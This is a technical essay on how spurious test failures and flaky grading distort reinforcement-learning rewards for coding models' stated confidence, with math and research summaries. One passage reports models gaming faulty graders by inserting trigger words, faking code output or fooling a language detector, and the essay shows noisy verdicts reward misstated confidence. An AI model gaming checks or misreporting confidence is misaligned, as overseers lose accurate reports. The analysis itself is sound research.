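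Some of the official limits were too tight. In its notes on version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) identifies eight tasks on which the reference solution or a valid method found by a leading model couldn't finish reliably with the resources provided.

For version 4.0, the developers followed Anthropic's procedure. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected to need, then chose a lower setting that left the scores unchanged. Every task now gives the agent eight hours. Terminal-Bench reports that frontier models rarely or never reach this limit, and that most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the model's output limit. However, Claude Sonnet 5 still times out sometimes. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

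The announcement doesn't include timeout rates for the old and new versions, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The developers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others, and some of those fixes may have helped. The eight hours apply to the agent's work, so the result is weak evidence about timeouts during grading.

Snorkel AI, one of the benchmark's reviewers, reports in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that every task had to pass with its reference solution and fail with no solution. A later review still found a few tasks that agents couldn't solve under the stated rules, including some whose time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumes. The earlier checks probably missed these limits because running a solution that is already written takes much less time than working it out.

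The benchmark's new version numbers reflect the difference between the two limits. Changing the agent's resources requires new attempts, because the agent might have worked differently, while changing the grading program only requires regrading the old ones. Similarly, a developer who finds that the grading limit was too short can regrade stored patches and keep the confidence the model stated for each one.

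### Processors, memory and flaky tests

A shortage of resources can also make tests fail without a timeout or memory kill. *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (Silva, Gruber and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Java-WebSocket, a networking library. A test closes a connection and immediately checks that its status is "closing", but another thread has to set that status. The test fails if that thread is too slow, which happened in 14 of 300 runs with four processors and in 54 with a tenth of a processor.

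The researchers ran the test suites of 52 projects in Java, JavaScript and Python under 27 combinations of resources, 300 times each. They called a flaky test *resource-affected* if its failure rate differed significantly between restricted and unrestricted runs. Of the 608 flaky tests they found, 283 (46.5%) were resource-affected. Restricting only the processor affected 109 tests, and restricting only memory affected 64. Of those 64, 52 belonged to a single Python project, Setuptools. Slower disks affected 12 tests and a slower network only one.

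These figures overstate what a developer should expect in ordinary grading. The researchers chose extreme restrictions, down to a tenth of a processor and half a gigabyte of memory, and selected projects where they could find flaky tests. The 46.5% is also a share of flaky tests, which are a small fraction of all tests. Above a level that varied by project, more resources brought no significant improvement. That fits Ding and colleagues' replay of SWE-bench patches, in which cutting the machine to a quarter of a processor changed almost no verdicts.

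In the same experiments, slower machines affected some projects much more than others. Seaborn's suite took an average of 9 minutes with four processors, 18 with half a processor and 30 with a quarter. A 20-minute limit would therefore leave plenty of time with four processors, little with half a processor and not enough with a quarter. The suite of Requests, a library for web communication, took 103 seconds with four processors and only about 20 seconds longer with a tenth of one, probably because it spends most of its time waiting for replies. No single multiplier can adjust both projects' time limits for a slower machine. None of the 52 projects gave guidance on the resources its tests need.

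In training, other work on the same machines can cause the shortage. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained models to write fast programs and ranked each program's speed against human solutions. When they timed unchanged code on the machines running the training, its rank moved by an average of 41.2 percentile points. They moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each run and corrected for gradual changes in the cluster's speed. A pass-or-fail verdict is much less sensitive than a speed ranking, because a delay matters only if it pushes a run past a limit. Many of the original programs also finished in under a tenth of a second, so tiny delays could change their rank. Still, the result is a good reason not to grade slow test suites on machines busy with training.

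### A test suite that runs close to its limit

Time limits cause many more failures when running times vary widely. For *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024), Berndt, Baltes and Bach repeatedly ran about 700 groups of SAP HANA tests on unchanged code. Timeouts accounted for about 70% of the flaky failures. When the researchers multiplied every limit by ten, the share of groups that were flaky over 100 runs fell from 49% to 17%, although the two figures come from different versions of the software. About a tenth of the remaining flaky failures were timeouts. In roughly half of those, tests ran for more than twice their limit, several at once on the same machine, and the researchers suspected broken hardware, which a longer limit wouldn't fix.

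They describe one group of tests in detail, using more than 500 runs. It usually finished in under two minutes, but occasionally took far longer. Suppose these tests grade patches for the date library, and 5% of patches contain an endless loop. The last column shows the average machine time per patch, including the patches that run until the limit:

| Time limit | Correct patches that time out (f) | Average time for a correct patch | Average time for all patches |
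|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 15% | 1.55 minutes | 1.62 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 4% | 1.77 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| 31 minutes | None observed | 2.12 minutes | 3.56 minutes |

The developers set the limit at three minutes, almost twice the average running time, and 15% of runs still timed out. If eight correct patches are graded independently, the chance that at least one times out is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%. Doubling the limit to six minutes lowers that chance to 28% and adds only 22% to the machine time. Eliminating timeouts in the remaining 4% of runs requires a limit of 31 minutes, which increases the average machine time by another 80%.

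The calculation assumes that every correct patch runs at the same speed. If a correct patch doubles the time of every run, it passes a six-minute limit only when the original suite would have finished within three minutes, so its f is 15% instead of 4%. Running the gold patch doesn't reveal this problem. It would pass three control runs in a row 88% of the time (0.96³), so a developer might reasonably conclude that the limit was long enough.

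Berndt and colleagues set a separate limit for each group of tests based on its past running times. This removed 80% of the flaky timeouts and reduced the median limit from 15 minutes to 11. A flat limit of two hours removed 99.5% of the flaky timeouts, and SAP adopted it as a first step because it was easier to explain and implement. The cost comparison also favoured the flat limit, but the comparison left out tests that hang until the limit, which are the main drawback of a long limit. A model in training may write endless loops much more often than SAP's developers do. If 5% of patches hang, a two-hour limit raises the average grading time in the example to about eight minutes, four times the average with a six-minute limit.

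## How spurious failures distort the reward for stated confidence

With a six-minute limit, the tests in the last example time out on 4% of correct patches. A model trained on those verdicts and rewarded for stating its confidence accurately learns over time how often its patches pass the tests rather than how often they are correct.

### The probability of a pass

The spurious-failure rate f and the spurious-pass rate g are enough to calculate the effect. If the patch is correct with probability p, the probability of a pass is

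p′ = (1 − f)p + g(1 − p)

The first term covers correct patches that survive grading, and the second covers incorrect ones that slip through. The formula treats the noise as uniform, with the same f for every correct patch and the same g for every incorrect one. It also assumes that the model can't see a bad run coming. (The next section deals with noise that a model can recognize.)

A scoring rule gives a penalty of S(q, 1) after a pass and S(q, 0) after a failure, so the expected penalty is

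p′ S(q, 1) + (1 − p′) S(q, 0)

This is the same expression as for a perfectly graded patch whose true probability is p′, so any strictly proper score has its lowest expected penalty at q = p′. Switching from the Brier score to another proper score therefore can't fix the problem.

For a patch with p = 0.95, f = 0.05 and g = 0, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which understates the patch's chance of being correct by almost five percentage points. Patches with a stated confidence of 0.90 are then correct 94.7% of the time (0.90 / 0.95), so a developer who reads the number as a probability of correctness will underestimate how often they are correct.

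Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, derive the same effect for classifiers. When some training labels are wrong, a strictly proper loss pushes a classifier towards the probability of the recorded label instead of the true one. They study symmetric noise, in which every class is equally likely to be mislabelled. In one demonstration, they trained a simple neural network with 20% of the training labels wrong. Its accuracy on clean test data was 0.984, compared with 0.992 for a network trained on clean labels, but its predicted probabilities were clearly less certain. That fits the formula, which turns a probability of 1 into 0.8 when f and g are both 0.2.

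Their result on accuracy doesn't fully apply to spurious failures, which are one-sided. A patch with p = 0.51 is more likely correct than not, but at f = 0.05 it has only a 48% chance of passing. The ranking of patches stays the same under uniform noise, because p′ rises with p whenever f + g is below 1. Such noise therefore does little harm to a developer who only wants to review the least certain patches first, but it does harm one who needs nine in ten of the patches rated at 90% confidence to be correct.

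Testing the trained model on more verdicts won't reveal the error if the same noise affects them. Suppose a model submits 1,000 patches with p = 0.99 and f = 0.05. About 940 pass. If the model states 0.99 each time, its measured calibration error is about 0.05. If it states 0.94, the measured error is close to zero, even though 0.94 is further from the true value of p. *LWCal* (2026), which presents a calibration method for classifiers of tabular data, addresses the related problem that standard ways of adjusting a finished model's confidence can become unreliable when the labels they use are wrong.

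### Confident claims lose the most

Since p′ can never exceed 1 − f, stating a confidence above 1 − f always gives a lower expected reward than stating 1 − f. If f is 0.05, a model that states 0.99 would do better on average with 0.95, even if the patch is certain to be correct. This follows from Tan and colleagues' condition for honest confidence. Under any reward that meets the condition, the expected reward rises as q approaches the probability of the rewarded event and falls once q passes it, and any q above 1 − f is already past that probability.

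When g = 0, an incorrect patch always fails, so a model that knows its patch is wrong faces no matching penalty for stating 0. The gap between the true probability and the best stated confidence is fp. At f = 0.05, the gap is half a percentage point when p = 0.1 and almost five points when p = 0.99.

The same asymmetry appears in the reward for a single attempt. Under RLCR, a pass earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a failure earns −q², so one spurious failure costs the model

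1 − (1 − q)² + q² = 2q

A spurious failure lowers the reward by 1.8 at a stated confidence q of 0.9, by 0.2 at 0.1 and by nothing at 0. Giving the Brier term less weight makes this reduction depend less on q but doesn't remove the dependence. With a weight of one third, which Xuan and colleagues tried in one variant, the reduction is (2 + 2q)/3, or 1.27 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.67 at 0.

A positive g would create the opposite error at the low end. If g were 0.05, the best stated confidence for a patch certain to be wrong would be 0.05. g is probably much smaller than f in most repository tasks, because one accident can fail a correct patch, while an incorrect patch passes only if every test that should have caught it happens to pass. The exceptions are tasks with faulty grading programs, such as those that apply the gold patch themselves. When the grading program applies the gold patch,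 g is 1 and the best stated confidence is 1 for any patch.

### Brier and log scores under the same noise

All proper scores share the same wrong target, but they differ in how much a model loses by ignoring it. For the Brier score, the extra cost of stating the true p is (p − p′)². Take p = 0.99, f = 0.05 and g = 0, so that p′ = 0.9405. The extra cost is 0.0495², or about 0.0025. For the log score it is

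0.9405 ln(0.9405 / 0.99) + 0.0595 ln(0.0595 / 0.01) ≈ 0.058

The two scores use different scales, so the extra penalties are easier to compare as percentages of the lowest expected penalty the model could get. That minimum is 0.056 for the Brier score and 0.226 for the log score. Stating 0.99 raises the expected penalty by about 4% under the Brier score and 26% under the log score.

The difference grows as the patches get better. If p rises to 0.999 and the model states it, the Brier penalty is still about 0.0025, since it can never exceed f² when g is 0. The log penalty rises to 0.15 and has no upper limit as p approaches 1. Rare spurious failures therefore have a bounded effect on a model trained with the Brier score, but under the log score a few of them can outweigh hundreds of confident, correct statements.

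The Brier score is also affected, because 0.0025 is an average over many attempts and training adds up small differences. Its effect on the model is weaker, though. At a stated confidence of 0.99, the log score's expected penalty is about 50 times as steep as the Brier score's. In a short training run with the Brier score, the model might stay close to the true probability because the pull away from it is weak.

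### The incentive to write correct patches

RLCR also rewards the model for passing, so noise could in principle damage the code as well as the confidence. Replacing p with p′ in the earlier formula gives an expected reward of

p′² − (q − p′)²

The model's expected reward is highest when it states q = p′, and is then p′². If g is 0, this equals (1 − f)²p². At f = 0.05, the expected reward for any patch is 90.25% of what it would be under perfect grading, so raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.153 instead of 0.170. The model still does best by writing the patch most likely to be correct, although it gains about a tenth less from each improvement. The incentive would reverse only if f + g exceeded 1, because a correct patch would then be less likely to pass than an incorrect one.

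Non-uniform noise can reverse the order of two patches much sooner. Suppose the model can fix the leap-year bug in two ways. The first uses a new package and is correct 95% of the time, but 10% of its correct versions fail because the grading machine can't always load the package. The second uses only existing code and is correct 90% of the time, and 2% of its correct versions fail spuriously. The first method passes 85.5% of the time and the second 88.2%, so their best expected rewards are 0.731 and 0.778. Training would favour the second method, although it produces twice as many incorrect patches.

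### Rewards with a threshold

Some developers want the model to claim success only when it is sure enough, and to withhold the claim otherwise, rather than state a probability. Tan and colleagues describe a reward of this kind, which Kalai and colleagues proposed for models that may decline to answer a question. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is the required confidence. If the same reward is used for patches with a threshold of 0.95, the model receives a penalty of 19 when it claims success and the verdict is a failure.

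With accurate verdicts, a claim pays on average if p is above t. With spurious failures and g = 0, it pays only if (1 − f)p is above t, so p has to exceed t/(1 − f):

| f | p needed, threshold 0.90 | p needed, threshold 0.95 | Expected reward for claiming a certainly correct patch, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.950 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.918 | 0.969 | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | 0.938 | 0.990 | 0.20 |
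| 0.05 | 0.947 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.957 | impossible | −0.20 |

At f = 0.06, even a patch that is certain to be correct passes only 94% of the time. Claiming success earns 0.94 − 0.06 × 19 = −0.20 on average, so the model does best by never claiming success. A developer who sees this may conclude that the model has poor judgment.

The model could also keep withholding claims after someone repairs the grading machine. Once it withholds on every attempt at a task, all eight attempts in a group earn 0 and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Training would then change nothing until the model happened to make a claim.

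RLCR avoids this sudden breakdown, and theory by Tan and colleagues helps to explain why. They show that averaging threshold rewards over many values of t produces a reward for stated confidence. Suppose a program draws t at random before each attempt, with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds come up more often than high ones. The model states q, and this counts as a claim if q is above t. The average reward is then 1 − (1 − q)² after a pass and −q² after a failure, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Only a fraction f² of the draws exceed 1 − f, where no claim can earn a positive reward on average. At f = 0.06, that is 0.36% of draws. If a developer instead fixes the threshold at 0.95, every attempt has a threshold above 1 − f.

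### Better models, worse feedback

A fixed spurious-failure rate does more damage as models improve because, as the earlier example of 100 patches showed, spurious failures make up a growing share of all failures. With g = 0, that share is

fp / (fp + 1 − p)

The table applies this to 10,000 patches at f = 0.02, with p as the average probability that a patch is correct:

| p | Genuine failures | Spurious failures | Spurious share |
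|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 160 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| 0.98 | 200 | 196 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 66% |

A developer can reasonably ignore a 2% rate of spurious failures when the model solves half its tasks. Once the model solves 99% of them, about two in three failures are spurious. This happens earlier on easy tasks, where a model of average ability may already be correct 99% of the time.

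A model also needs failures to learn the difference between a good patch and an excellent one. With accurate grading, patches with p = 0.95 fail five times as often as patches with p = 0.99. At f = 0.02, the failure rates are 6.9% and 3.0%, so the weaker patches fail only 2.3 times as often. The model therefore needs more attempts to learn this distinction, which matters most to someone who wants to merge patches without review.

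GRPO's normalization adds to the problem. Suppose all eight attempts at the leap-year task are correct, each with a stated confidence of 0.9. If all eight pass, their rewards are equal, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one fails spuriously, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. Training then makes a correct patch and an honest statement less likely, and the group's whole update comes from the spurious failure. At f = 0.02, about 15% of groups in which every patch is correct have at least one spurious failure (1 − 0.98⁸).

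### Experiments with random errors

No known experiment adds test noise to a confidence reward for code, so the predictions above about stated confidence rest on mathematics. Damani and colleagues trained models with RLCR on questions and mathematics problems, where verdicts can also be wrong. For HotpotQA, they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference text, which can reject a right answer worded differently. The models' low calibration error there is therefore best read as a measure of how well they predicted a match. Damani and colleagues didn't measure how often exact matching gave the wrong verdict, so the result can't show how much those errors changed stated confidence.

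Researchers have tested noisy verdicts more directly with plain pass-or-fail rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python programming problems with GRPO. They took the result of each problem's tests as the truth and then flipped it at random with fixed probabilities. After two passes through the data, or 1,410 training steps, they measured how often the model solved 594 other problems on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%. Each result is an average over five runs:

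| f | g | 1 − f − g | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model still improved when 70% of its correct programs failed, a far higher rate than careful studies find in maintained test environments. It stopped improving at about f + g = 1, where the incentive in RLCR would also disappear. Just past that point, it lost nearly all its ability. The flipped verdicts may not be the only cause of this loss. The training software also gave zero to any answer over the length limit, and Rad and colleagues note that declining models may write longer answers.

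Their theory predicts that noise changes how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as f + g stays below 1. The results agree with the prediction about speed, but they can't confirm the one about where the model ends up, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrected rewards from the same two error rates.

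The reassuring half of the prediction does not hold for stated confidence, even in theory. More training helps a model find correct patches despite the noise, but it also moves the model's stated confidence closer to p′, which is the wrong value.

The experiment also says little about strong models. With f and g giving the same value of 1 − f − g, the model did better with spurious failures than with spurious passes (16.0% against 14.6%), and Rad and colleagues suggest that spurious failures are the more tolerable kind. But the model started with 87% of its programs wrong. Their own formula for the gap between the average advantage of correct and incorrect attempts gives a different answer for a model that is nearly always right. In the notation used here, the gap is

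(1 − f − g) / √(p′(1 − p′))

where p is the share of attempts that are correct. A larger gap means faster learning from that share of correct attempts:

| Correct attempts | No noise | f = 0.05, g = 0 | f = 0, g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.51 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 4.02 | 9.79 |

When 13% of patches are correct, spurious failures shrink the gap by only 3%. When 99% are correct, they shrink it by 60%, while spurious passes at the same rate have little effect. This is because GRPO gives each failure a large negative advantage when failures are rare, and with f = 0.05, most of those failures belong to correct patches. The theory also predicts that, over a long training run of time t, the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/t² without spurious failures but only 1/t with them. Nobody seems to have tested this with a model that already writes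 correct patches on nearly every attempt.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips resemble the failures caused by a dropped connection more than those caused by a missing package. If every patch that uses a certain package fails, a model can learn to avoid that package. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this kind of consistent error with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, and chose the difficulty so that training with accurate grading raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

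In one experiment, the grading program rejected every correct answer that contained a common formatting mark. The models first stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic, reaching about the same final accuracy as with error-free grading. In a more extreme case, the program rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost every correct answer failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the program's language detector misidentify the language. Both models improved, but after a longer delay.

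These results suggest that f can fall during training without anyone repairing the grading program, because the model changes what it writes. This is harmless in arithmetic, where formatting doesn't affect the sum. But a coding model might learn to avoid new packages or slow but thorough methods, even when an issue requires them. It would then look well calibrated on patches it had written to avoid the grading program's faults.

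Errors in the model's favour did more harm. When the grading program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to begin with that word and accuracy levelled off lower. When the trigger was "python", they wrote imitation code with an invented output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict which would happen. Most spurious passes in code grading are less dangerous because the model can't cause them on purpose. An exception would be a crash that a patch could trigger and that the grading program records as a success.

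Egashira and colleagues also point out a limit to the view that false failures do little harm. If the grading program rejects every answer in one domain, the model can't find a way around the fault and learns nothing from training there. The same happens with a repository task whose image is broken.

### Which wrong verdicts affect training

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* studies how wrong verdicts affect GRPO training on real repository tasks. These verdicts are wrong because of what the tests check, such as the exact wording of a warning that the issue never specifies. Before the audit, the researchers removed tasks with flaky fail-to-pass tests, tests that needed the network, or gold patches that failed. The figures below therefore don't measure spurious failures, but GRPO receives the same zero reward whatever the cause.

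The researchers had models from two companies judge every check in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 tasks from SWE-Gym. They counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected an alternative fix that the models had written and run and considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of the tasks were flawed. They then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 512 of the original tasks and recorded which groups produced different rewards and could therefore affect the model:

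| Flawed tasks, by result before training | Share of all groups | Share of groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved in eight attempts | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved | 16.6% | 19.5% |

The never-solved tasks wasted computing time but hardly influenced the model, because nearly all attempts at them got zero. The sometimes-solved tasks supplied almost a fifth of the groups that influenced it. For 20 of these tasks, the researchers could remove every questionable check and regrade the failed patches, and 30% of those patches passed.

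Persistent and intermittent failures should differ in much the same way under a plain reward. A broken image fails all eight attempts, so its effect cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average, whereas a flaky test fails only some attempts and leaves a difference for GRPO to reinforce. Dropping tasks that a model never solves mostly removes the persistent failures, which are nearly harmless. This filtering gave no clear benefit in the audit's experiments, while training on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty raised scores on two other benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points compared with training on the original tasks. The gain could come from fewer wrong verdicts or from replacing impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones, and the experiments can't separate the two.

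With a confidence reward, attempts with the same verdict can earn different rewards. Suppose a broken image fails eight correct leap-year patches, four with a stated confidence of 0.9 and four with 0.6. Under the plain reward, all eight get zero and the group has no effect on training. Under RLCR, the patches with 0.9 get −0.81 and those with 0.6 get −0.36, which become advantages of −1 and +1. Training then pushes the model towards the lower confidence, although the higher one was closer to the truth. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be just as large if the stated confidences had been 0.90 and 0.89. Some variants leave out that division, so their advantages would shrink with the difference between the rewards.

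Tasks that give no training signal under the plain reward can thus teach underconfidence under RLCR. Dropping never-solved tasks might help more with a confidence reward than it did in the audit. But it would also remove the genuinely hard tasks that should teach a model to state low confidence, and without them the model could become overconfident. The pass count alone can't separate hard tasks from broken ones, but the gold-patch control can catch faults that affect every patch.

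## Whether the model should predict correct code or a passing run

Spurious failures are concentrated in certain repositories, so a model that trains on many tasks can learn where to expect them. Uniform noise lowers the model's stated confidence but leaves its ranking of patches correct, while noise it can recognize also changes the ranking.

Suppose half of the training tasks come from the date library, whose test runs never fail spuriously (f = 0), and half from a chat server, whose runs fail spuriously 30% of the time (f = 0.3). The model writes one patch for each repository, and each patch has a probability p = 0.9 of being correct. If wrong patches always fail, the date patch passes 90% of the time and the chat patch passes 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time. A model scored on test verdicts therefore learns to state 0.9 for the date patch and 0.63 for the chat patch.

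Now suppose each repository has 100 such patches and another 100 with p = 0.7:

| Patches | True probability | Confidence learned from verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Date library, better half | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Date library, weaker half | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chat server, better half | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Chat server, weaker half | 0.70 | 0.49 |

If a developer merges the 200 patches with the highest stated confidence, all of them come from the date library and about 40 are wrong. Merging by true probability would let in only 20 wrong ones. The AUROC for correctness is 0.66 for the true probabilities and 0.58 for the stated confidence, so ranking by stated confidence loses half of the advantage over chance. The usual evaluation measures AUROC against verdicts, where the stated confidence scores 0.69 and the true probabilities 0.60, so a developer who has only verdicts would pick the worse ranking.

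The order of patches within each repository stays the same, so someone choosing between several patches for one issue loses little, unless flaky tests, broken environments or timeouts are more likely to affect some of those patches than others. The loss is large for someone deciding which changes to review across many projects.

*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that when a model is trained to rank examples using noisy labels, the correct ranking is still optimal if the error rate depends only on the true label. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a similar result for a broad class of noise that varies from one example to the next. The noise in the two repositories falls outside any class with this guarantee, because a model trained on even unlimited verdicts would rank a date patch with p = 0.7 above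 a chat patch with p = 0.9.

### What a model could recognize

Before it writes any code, a coding agent can see which repository it is in, which test framework the project uses, whether the code is asynchronous, and whether the tests contact a server. It also runs tests while it works, and a test that fails and then passes on unchanged code is direct evidence of noise.

Such evidence can change the best stated confidence considerably. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to a repository being like the date library or like the chat server. For a patch with p = 0.9, the best confidence to state is 0.765. The model then runs the existing tests several times on the original code, where accidents happen as often as in grading. These runs provide no information about the patch, so p stays at 0.9. If a run fails and the next one passes, the repository is the noisy kind and the best confidence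 drops to 0.63. After three clean runs, the probability that the repository is noisy falls to 26%, and the best confidence rises to 0.83.

Some evidence suggests that models trained to state their confidence learn to use incidental cues. Hathidara trained agents on recorded episodes from a household game, a text adventure and a shopping site. A simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the three tasks, while the trained agents' stated confidence reached 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. With those two cues controlled for, the confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so part of its apparent predictive accuracy came from how far the episode had progressed. None of these tasks involved flaky tests, but the reward favors using a repository's name just as it favors using the step number, if the name predicts the outcome.

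### How well flaky tests can be predicted

Software engineers have tried for years to predict flaky tests without rerunning them, and their results show how informative the cues are. *Flakify* (2021) presents a classifier that reads only the code of a test. It reported an F1 score of 98% on IDoFT, a public collection of flaky tests, and 79% on a dataset labelled by 10,000 reruns. (F1 combines the share of flagged tests that are flaky with the share of flaky tests that get flagged.)

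Much of that success came from how the researchers measured it. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* that Flakify's program kept using a model that had already trained on the test examples. The non-flaky examples in IDoFT were also repaired versions of flaky tests, so a classifier could learn to spot the repair. Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* that, in one project, looking for a single line that resets a counter gave an F1 of 96%.

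Gültekin and colleagues built a cleaner dataset of 54,468 tests from 57 projects, in which a test counted as non-flaky only if 500 runs all agreed. They then trained their own version of the classifier and divided the data in two ways:

| Division of the tests | F1 of the classifier | F1 from calling every test flaky |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with the same projects in training and evaluation | 0.746 | 0.047 |
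| By project, with only new projects in evaluation | 0.035 | 0.054 |

The second row shows that the classifier fails as a general detector, but the first row is the worrying one for a confidence reward. It shows that the classifier became fairly good at finding flaky tests in projects it had already seen. A coding model may train on hundreds of tasks from the same project, so it could learn to predict that project's flaky tests too. What it learns there would probably be useless or misleading in a new repository.

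Some kinds of flakiness can be recognized even in unfamiliar projects. On FlakeBench, a curated dataset, the same method found 261 of 263 flaky tests in projects that were new to it. Gültekin and colleagues suggest this is because FlakeBench's flaky tests come from a collection limited to cases with a recognizable cause, such as unordered collections and asynchronous waits. All these tests were written for Java or closely related languages.

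General language models did badly at identifying flaky tests without extra training. Berndt and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480b only the code of each test. The best Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.27 on IDoFT and 0.17 on FlakeBench. Two reviewers then judged how easily a Java developer could have spotted 50 flaky tests. They thought a developer could easily spot a test that relied on the order of fields in a JSON file, but not one that failed because another function had changed a shared variable. A current coding agent could open that other function and run the test, so it could probably recognize more flaky tests than these scores suggest.

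Sun, Ståhl and Sandahl (2025), in *A Large Language Model Approach to Classify Flakiness in C++ Projects*, report that fine-tuned models can accurately identify the cause of a known flaky test. But they had only 55 real C++ tests, which they expanded to 362 by having GPT-4 rename variables and change constants.

A test's past results predict flakiness better than its code does. On 100 flaky and 100 non-flaky samples from a large automotive project, Gruber and colleagues reached an F1 of 95.5% using past results and recent code changes. In a real suite, where perhaps 2% of tests are flaky, the same error rates would make about seven in ten warnings false. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose non-flaky tests that were hard to classify. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* reports that in Chromium, assuming that any test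 that had flaked before would flake again identified 87.8% of flaky failures with a precision of 99.8%. A coding model doesn't normally see such records, but hundreds of rewards from one repository contain similar information.

Even a test known to be flaky can fail because of a real fault. The Chromium researchers also trained a classifier on the words in the tests' code, and although its precision was 99.2%, it labelled 76.2% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. When they predicted individual failures instead, using data from the run as well, the MCC rose from 0.20 to only 0.42. A model can therefore learn that a repository is unreliable much more easily than it can learn which of its own failures there were spurious.

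### The case for predicting the verdict

Supporters of predicting the verdict can argue that it is observable. Every grading run produces a definite result, whereas nobody can reliably determine correctness by reading a patch, and even expert reviewers disagree about it. This is a good reason to compute the reward from verdicts, but it doesn't follow that the model should predict the verdict rather than correctness. Similarly, a doctor uses a thermometer reading to estimate the patient's temperature, and adjusts the estimate if the thermometer runs low.

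Developers can also check calibration to the verdict on thousands of patches with little effort. But the model in the two-repository example passes this check perfectly. Its chat patches with a stated confidence of 0.63 pass 63% of the time, but 90% of them are correct. Checking against correctness takes more work per patch but needs far fewer patches when the error is this large. If a developer had 50 of those chat patches carefully reviewed and regraded on a reliable machine, about 45 would be correct, compared with the 31 or 32 that the stated confidence implies.

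The best practical argument for predicting a passing run is that developers also have to get their changes through unreliable test runs. Parry (2023) cites a survey in which 56% of developers saw flaky tests in their current projects at least once a month. Companies also find it worthwhile to predict test results. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* describes a model that estimates each test's probability of failing on a proposed change, so the company can skip tests that are very unlikely to find a problem.

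However, these developers seldom care about the result of a single run. Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times and accepts the change if any rerun passes. Suppose the chat server's spurious failures all come from one test that fails independently 30% of the time. The chance that a correct patch fails six times in a row is 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%. A patch with p = 0.9 would then be accepted about 90% of the time, so 0.63 would be a poor forecast even for a developer who only cares about getting the change accepted. Reruns don't help with persistent failures. Even then, the developer needs a forecast for their own test system, which may not share the faults of the machine that graded the training runs. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues, 2018) describes a method used at Facebook that allows for flaky results because its purpose is to find faulty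 changes.

### The case for predicting correctness

Most people who ask a coding model how confident it is want to know whether the code works. A low number is a reason to inspect the patch, and inspecting a good patch because a test server is unreliable wastes their time. But a program that schedules merges may need only the chance that the next run passes, and for that purpose 0.63 is the right answer.

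Confidence about correctness should also carry over better to new conditions. If someone repairs the chat server's tests, its patches will pass 90% of the time, but a model trained on the old verdicts will keep predicting 63% until someone retrains it. A capable model might adjust to the more reliable environment if its training had included both reliable and unreliable versions of similar repositories. But if it has only learned to associate a repository's name with failure, as the classifiers seem to have done, it has no basis for adjusting.

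If the prompt asks for the probability that the patch is correct, training on test verdicts also teaches the model to give a false answer. Suppose the model truthfully states 0.9 for a chat patch that has a 0.63 probability of passing. Under RLCR, its expected reward is 0.63² − 0.27² = 0.324, compared with 0.397 if it states 0.63. Changing the prompt to ask for the probability of a pass would make 0.63 a truthful answer, and a developer who can only score predictions against verdicts should at least do this. The new wording doesn't help users who need to know whether the code is correct, and it harms them if an application still displays the number as confidence in the patch.

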